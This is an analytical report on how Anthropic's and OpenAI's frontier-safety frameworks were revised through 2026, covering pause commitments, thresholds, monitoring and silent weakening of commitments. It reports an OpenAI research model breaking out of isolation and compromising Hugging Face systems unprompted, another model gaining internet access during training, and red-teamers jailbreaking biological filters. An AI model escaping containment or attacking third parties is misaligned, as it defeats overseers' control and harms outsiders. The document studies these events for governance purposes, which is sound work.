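METR's 2023 post introducing responsible scaling policies suggested an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if other companies' progress posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

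The exception in the first version of Anthropic's policy was much narrower. As Williams and Freund quote it, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer would "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

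This was a large change, because the first clause described something close to a war, whereas a competitor with weaker safeguards is normal in a competitive industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog for every version. The entry for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes but not this one, so Anthropic appears to have made the revision silently.

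Karnofsky writes that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. This fairly describes METR's proposal and version 2 of the policy, but it overstates what the 2023 text said.

### From version 1 to version 2.2

Before releasing version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic checked how well it had kept to the first version. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls on its page of policy updates. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, it did not design its tests to establish the required safety buffer, a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

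Version 2.0 relaxed the rules behind some of these failures. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, or to a fourfold increase in effective compute, and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic would now have to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance. Anthropic said it dropped the buffer because nobody could yet measure one with confidence. If so, keeping the number would have been hardening, though a company invites suspicion when it removes a rule it has just missed. The new version also added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research, and required written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

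In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold in two. The first level, AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and the second, AI R&D-5, to one that could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It reported this and gave a reason in the changelog, but left it out of the summary on the updates page, where it called the changes minor.

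In version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal a model. It reasoned that large numbers of people would be more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its restrictions, than through theft. This reasoning is plausible for biological weapons, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first had to apply the standard.

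### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated ASL-3 that May because it could no longer show convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons. The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The company also limited how much data could leave its network, which makes it harder to copy out a file as large as the model's weights.

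Karnofsky cites this as the best evidence that the policy worked. The classifiers needed help from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. He is less sure that the work was the best use of everyone's effort. He also criticizes the security work, because employees disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Under one interpretation, the standard was unrealistic in the time available. Under the other, Anthropic probably met it without the new network limits.

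The commenter who had predicted the ASL-4 rewrite doubted even the safeguards' success, estimating that someone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work. Others pointed out that the cited example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind that example agreed, but said the team had later bypassed the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had fixed the flaw after they reported it. The safeguards seem to have made misuse harder but not impossible.

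### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The table compares it with version 2.2, mostly following Williams and Freund.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it lacks adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
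| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | One, a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, also covering some internal models |
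| Future work | Safeguards specified for two levels ahead | A public Roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding |

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. Under the new one, it starts from weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could in theory produce the same behaviour, but Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. The starting point then matters a great deal, because Anthropic will go ahead by default where the old policy would have had it hold back.

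On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for its more capable models, and Risk Reports now cover some of the same ground, so the analysis continues, but Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable.

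Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why. This was one of several changes that its announcement did not mention. Anthropic now covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

### The case for the change

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, but that doesn't establish whether they are dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. This made the thresholds a poor way to warn the rest of the world about danger.

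Second, Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Third, some of the higher requirements looked impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the top level of its security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

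Karnofsky adds an argument from inside the company, in a section of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* about "the wrong incentives". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company so severely that the effect would be similar. Teams lacked the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work because the goal seemed out of reach. They could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement did not apply soon.

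The same requirement affected how Anthropic judged its models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would force it to pause or slow down, which would badly damage the business and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His account is more credible because it is unflattering to his employer, but it also supports the change he wanted.

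He concluded that goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. A runner, for example, finishes a 5-kilometre race faster by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for a world record. The Roadmap therefore contains goals that the teams responsible for them believe they can reach.

Karnofsky also rejects the idea that a pause would at least alert people to the danger. While the evidence remains ambiguous, he expects a company that paused to look deluded and its rivals to find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances but does not trust himself to specify them in advance.

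Karnofsky's account of the pressure is persuasive, but it supports more than one remedy. Banks had a similar reason to keep their value-at-risk low, but supervisors had to approve their models. Anthropic could likewise have kept the consequence of crossing a threshold and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed it. Instead, it mostly removed the consequence. Version 3.0 requires external review only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic has heavily redacted the public report. Karnofsky defends this by saying that suitable reviewers are scarce and the practice is untested. He concedes that the requirement should ideally apply earlier, and that it doesn't partly because time was limited.

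### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The commenter who had warned about ASL-4 also made the fullest case that Anthropic broke a promise, counting more than a dozen times that employees had called the policy binding. The commenter believed these assurances had affected other people's plans. Some supporters of racing China to build advanced AI had dismissed the danger that China would steal the models, because Anthropic had committed to preventing the theft.

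The two sides argued mainly about an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had insisted that the policy clearly stated when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the text required at the time, and had not said it would never change. He had also always maintained that the policy's value depended on governments turning it into regulation. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses a clause allowing it to amend its privacy policy and shares them.

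Hubinger's distinction is valid, but few people would understand a commitment that way, and Anthropic's wording supports the critic. In October 2024 it described version 2.0 as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy" models without adequate safeguards. It used similar language in version 2.2, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for the change. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also says the rewrite took about a year of hard work, so the company could not revise the policy whenever it liked.

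### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but it represents their views, not the centre's. Their first reaction was mostly negative because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and would have attracted much more attention than a report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead.

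They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something in return. Using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, partly because they had never expected it to pause.

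They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They also worried that other companies might cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without adopting Risk Reports. If the problem really is that no company can act alone, they argued, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They thought it could also have made promises that would have burdened it little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

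Anthropic's progress on the Roadmap gives some evidence on whether softer goals work. Anthropic reported in April that it had met two of them, but one was only to launch some ambitious security projects. A harder goal was to build an internal system that could find as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system's results with those of the programme. This supports Karnofsky's prediction, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

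### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.2 slightly strengthened outside oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons by lowering the damage required and raising the ability required of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had set the threshold at a model that could significantly help a team create a weapon far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Under Version 3.3, a weapon as destructive as the pandemic was enough, but the model had to be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary expertise.

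The AI research threshold changed twice. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers working twice as fast. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose that AI capabilities had never improved by more than 10 points a year before AI began contributing to research, and that without its help progress would now have slowed to 6. With its help, progress is 12. Under version 3.1 this could count as crossing the threshold, because 12 is twice 6. Under version 3.4, progress must also be at least twice the earlier record, which would require 20. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration,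 and that progress might stay steady if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic described the change openly and its reasoning is coherent, but the change still loosened the policy.

The same version required that at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, down from all regular-clearance staff. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted the public version.

### Crossing the threshold

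The new research threshold soon mattered. METR had access to private information when it examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

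Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall progress and on the models it expected to build. A document about its newest model, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

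Karnofsky had said the old policy discouraged this kind of declaration, and it came nine months after Anthropic removed the penalty, which supports his argument. However, companies can face legal action for misleading investors, so the prospectus may partly explain the declaration. METR's review may have added pressure too.

Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to protect against state-level theft or pause, unless it used the escape clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must carry out its planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, and get an external review of its Risk Reports. It must delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

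On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up. Amodei still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The pause shows that a company can hold back models without having promised to. But the research threshold concerns the work models do inside the company, and withholding them from customers does not by itself slow that work.

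The rewrite rested partly on a political climate that Anthropic had described in February as hostile to regulation. That premise had also weakened by November, when Amodei was proposing federal legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself and the White House had endorsed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

### Whose purpose counts?

Three of the five questions have fairly clear answers. The policy's wording changed, and so did what Anthropic must do when a model crosses a threshold. The board made the decision, and one of the people who came up with the idea led the work, but the outsiders who had relied on the promise had no say. Anthropic announced the main change and defended it at length, but left some smaller changes unexplained.

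The other two questions, what the policy was for and whether the new version still serves that purpose, depend on whose intent counts. Karnofsky wanted to push companies to build safeguards, try out rules that governments could adopt, and spread knowledge about the risks. By that standard, much of version 3.0 is adaptation. It even keeps some of the honesty that METR wanted from a company using an escape clause, because Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to its competitors, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

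Anthropic's published commitment is a stricter standard. Careless competitors were a known problem by 2026, since METR had discussed them in 2023, and Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were already known. The ambiguity of the tests was a real discovery, but it is a better reason to change who judges the thresholds than to remove the consequences of crossing them. On this reading, Anthropic abandoned one of its stated limits, perhaps wisely, mainly because the disadvantages of keeping it had become clear.

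If we give most weight to what the drafters wrote at the time, we should favour the stricter standard. But Anthropic dropped the promise publicly, so this was a repeal rather than drift. The wider escape clause of October 2024 is closer to drift. It made the promise conditional on competitors' ordinary behaviour, but seven months later Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy.

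## What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025. While Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause nine months before it held back new models anyway, OpenAI's framework still required a halt to development at its highest threshold when one of the company's models, Astra, reached it in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but by then it had already started to change its practice.

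### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI called the first version a beta. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises its purpose as tracking, evaluating, forecasting and mitigating catastrophic risks. Evaluators scored each model from low to critical in four categories, first without safeguards and then with them. The score with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model and whether it could keep developing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed most of these rules.

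| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Release | Only if the model scores medium or lower after safeguards | A model with high capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
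| Further development | Only if the model scores high or lower after safeguards | At critical, OpenAI halts until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |

The release rules in the two versions are more similar than they look, and OpenAI might release the same model under either. Suppose a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI adds filters that block nearly all such requests. Under the first version, evaluators would score the model with its filters, and OpenAI could release it if it scored medium. Under the second, the model still counts as high, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, assesses the filters separately.

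The second approach gives a better picture of what the company has built, because stolen weights come without the filters. But the first version described what "medium" meant, while the advisory group now has to decide case by case what "sufficiently" requires. The group then sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The self-improvement category is more precise. A model reaches the critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic set its comparable threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, a much smaller speed-up.

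OpenAI gave several reasons for the new version. It expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it would need safeguards instead of relying on the models' limitations. It was also releasing models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Its changelog explains most but not all of the main changes.

### Why persuasion left the list

The 2025 version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit this definition and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying,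 and investigations of influence operations.

There is a reasonable case for removing persuasion, because a framework that can require a company to stop development probably works best if it covers only a few extreme dangers. But the first version was also about catastrophic risks, and its drafters had included persuasion. OpenAI removed it by applying new criteria, and did not cite evidence that models were less persuasive than the drafters had feared.

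The substitutes also work at a different stage. The first version barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored high on persuasion after safeguards, whereas usage rules let it release the model and then act against customers who misuse it. This is a looser restriction, even if one agrees that persuasion belongs elsewhere. OpenAI has had to return to part of the subject for legal reasons, and its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes harmful manipulation as a risk category.

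OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that materials are hard to obtain, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic gave less explanation when it removed the same weapons ten months later. Still, because a risk must be measurable to stay on the main list, OpenAI can drop a danger that is hard to study even if it is not small.

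### The clause on rivals

The 2025 version added an escape clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with high or critical capability in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, limiting how much its own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are. These conditions are stricter in one important respect than Anthropic's October 2024 clause, which could apply when a competitor was only on track to pass a threshold.

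The last condition requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the careless developer, but those safeguards could still be weak. If one company has almost none, all the others could reduce theirs to slightly more than that and still satisfy this condition. Only the requirement not to increase overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

The reasoning also applies better to misuse than to loss of control. A second model that gives instructions for an attack may add little danger if a rival's model already gives them to anyone, but OpenAI's model escaping its developer's control is no safer because a rival's model has already escaped.

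When the advisory group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. This provision is less conspicuous than the escape clause but could matter more. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the factor received, so a rival's conduct could influence a release decision without OpenAI ever using the escape clause.

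### The breach, and what version 2 had foreseen

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

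Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework warned that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. But for a model with high cyber capability, the framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) only when staff used the model on a large scale. A research model undergoing tests could fall outside that rule.

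The tests also had to run with some protections off. Under Version 2, evaluators are supposed to use a model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, so that they can see its full ability. This is sensible, but it makes safety during the tests depend more on isolation and monitoring. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. That is some reassurance about customers' use of the models, but less about tests that have to run without those safeguards.

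Monitoring was not running on the model either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating the model. Any system of capability thresholds has this weakness, since a threshold can't trigger a safeguard if the developer doesn't realise how capable the model is.

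### Did OpenAI halt development?

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra. Under version 2, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and stopped any Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

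OpenAI announced wider measures on 18 August. It had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for models it was preparing to release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its new monitoring system used classifiers to check a model's internal activity as it produced text. If the classifiers flagged something suspicious, automated investigators would examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing a run needed.

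By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold. OpenAI still planned to release Astra soon, but would limit the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, which it acknowledged would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Astra is now on the market as GPT-6 Astra.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads the rule, which doesn't specify how much work has to stop. Version 2 says to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. OpenAI halted some of the work, and the September post discusses the safeguards it required, so one can argue that it met the condition within a month. On a stricter reading, "halt further development" covers all Astra development, including work that met the new controls.

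The timing is harder to defend. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. That would have let it set the standard without a particular product waiting for approval. Instead, it worked out the standard when Astra was nearly ready, and the April 2025 text was still in force when the company declared the threshold crossed. The safeguards OpenAI chose may be good, but it chose them knowing that Astra's release depended on them.

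### The second pause and the November document

On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added more barriers.

That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Version 2 has no capability threshold for misalignment, but it does require safeguards against a misaligned model at the upper levels. OpenAI may therefore have been applying the framework, or a newer standard that it had not yet added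 to the framework.

On 28 September, OpenAI published its plans for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. It hoped these documents would eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that developers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power must make. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

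OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next:

- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
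- During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and then relies more on these and on classifiers.
- During external deployment, OpenAI adds more tests, including outside tests for its most capable models, and investigates misuse after release.

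If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The November document fills much of the gap that the July breach exposed, since research models now have their own safeguards well before anyone decides to release them. But it does not replace the Preparedness Framework, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

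### Thresholds or incidents?

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said its August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Comparing each measure with version 2 suggests that this is partly right.

| Step in 2026 | What prompted it | What version 2 required |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in some work that could run code or use the internet | The July breach | A review of safeguards that had failed |
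| Pause in some Astra work, from 7 August | Possible critical cyber capability | Extra safeguards, and a halt at critical until OpenAI had specified them |
| Two-week training pause and delay to the largest run, announced on 18 August | Both the breach and Astra's capability | Action on Astra, but no general pause |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | A research model's internet access | A review of safeguards that had failed |
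| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Adequate safeguards against misalignment at the upper levels |

The Astra pause of 7 August is the best evidence that a written threshold can influence a company. OpenAI named the threshold, admitted it could not rule out having reached it, and acted before it was sure. Karnofsky had recommended this buffer. OpenAI had also tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top level for biology, so it was responding to thresholds before the breach. In December 2025, it had said it was planning as though new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

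The breach probably still affected the Astra decision. It had just shown OpenAI that its isolation could fail, which made a model with stronger cyber abilities more worrying. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have stopped as much work without the breach. The answer is clearer for the September pause, because no threshold was involved.

At OpenAI, shocks tightened safeguards beyond what the Preparedness Framework required. The Korean War also changed practice more than NSC-68 had on its own, but that shock loosened a limit on spending.

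### When practice gets ahead of the text

The framework's purpose, to prevent catastrophic harm from OpenAI's models, has stayed much the same since 2023. Most of what OpenAI did in 2026 serves that purpose better than the 2025 text did. OpenAI was adapting to the breach, which had revealed a danger during research that deployment rules could not contain. This was not decoupling, because the new measures used computing power and delayed training.

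The 2025 revision is more mixed. It improved the framework by assessing capabilities and safeguards separately, and OpenAI explained its main changes, but removing persuasion and adding the clause on rivals both loosened the framework. I would not call the persuasion change drift without better evidence of what the 2023 drafters feared, though new criteria alone are a weak justification for it. OpenAI's leadership had the final say on safeguards, with oversight from the board. Historians can tell whether Kennan objected, but OpenAI's internal arguments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original drafters did.

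OpenAI's view of competition may also have changed. Its 2025 clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its own safeguards in response to careless rivals. In late 2026 it proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal left the exact thresholds open. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which helps explain why it wanted others to follow the same rules.

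The delay in rewriting the framework matters because OpenAI's practice can become less strict as easily as it became stricter. A later team with a model to release might decide that training documents or offline research are no longer necessary, and unless OpenAI writes these measures into the framework, the team could drop them without revising it.

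## How often do revisions weaken safety frameworks, and do companies say so?

None of the twelve items in OpenAI's 2025 changelog mentions that a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models had become optional. Anthropic's October 2024 changelog didn't mention that the company had widened its escape clause. These could be isolated slips, so to check for a pattern, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it about three times as often as they strengthened it. Their accounts of the revisions clearly identified only about a third of the material changes. Both findings need qualifying, because the companies also added many new commitments and language models did much of the work of classifying the changes.

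### Scores at a single date

Most studies assess frameworks at a single point in time. The most detailed is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

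Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would reach 54 percent. Each of those provisions already appears in some company's framework, so many of the low scores probably reflect choices rather than limits on what is possible. But for 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may find it easier to promise things it will never have to do.

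The ranking also depends on what a scorecard covers. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5 and 20. SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered other safety work. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its ranking.

A low score doesn't show drift, because a framework that was always vague scores the same as one that became vague. Stelling and colleagues could observe change only at xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks during the assessment. They also noted that OpenAI's first framework had promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. By the time of the assessment, no company scored above 10 percent on looking for unknown risks. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for version 2.2 of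 its policy, which the company has since replaced.

### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, which gave nineteen revisions. The main analysis covers twelve of these and leaves out five for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

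Zhu compared the versions commitment by commitment, counting any statement that ties the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Relocated commitments appeared only in another document or in a list of recommendations. Zhu then searched the newer version for additions. The comparison produced 710 entries.

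A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Rewording a commitment at the same strength did not count. Dropping an item from a list that began with "including" was material, but dropping one introduced by "for example" was not. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

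Zhu then classified each change by what the company's own account of the revision, such as its changelog or announcement, disclosed. A change was announced if the account showed that the commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if the account named the commitment or its class without giving the direction or substance of the change, and silent otherwise.

### The silent revision rate

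The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has two forms:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 0.67 (58 of 86) on the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 0.31 (27 of 86) on the lenient measure, which does not.

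Anthropic announced that it was dropping its general promise to pause. It only partly announced a change to the timing of its assessments. In its post, it gave the new schedule for Risk Reports but did not say that a fourfold increase in effective compute would no longer trigger a full assessment. It did not mention dropping a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's account of this revision was by far the longest in the study, at about 14,000 words.

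The rate depends on how finely one divides the text. If a company writes in its changelog only that it "refined" its security rules, that could count as one partly announced change or five, depending on how many commitments one counts in the rules. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the document, the strict rate across all the companies fell from 64 to 49 percent and the lenient rate from 30 to 20 percent.

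### What the revisions did

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
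| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
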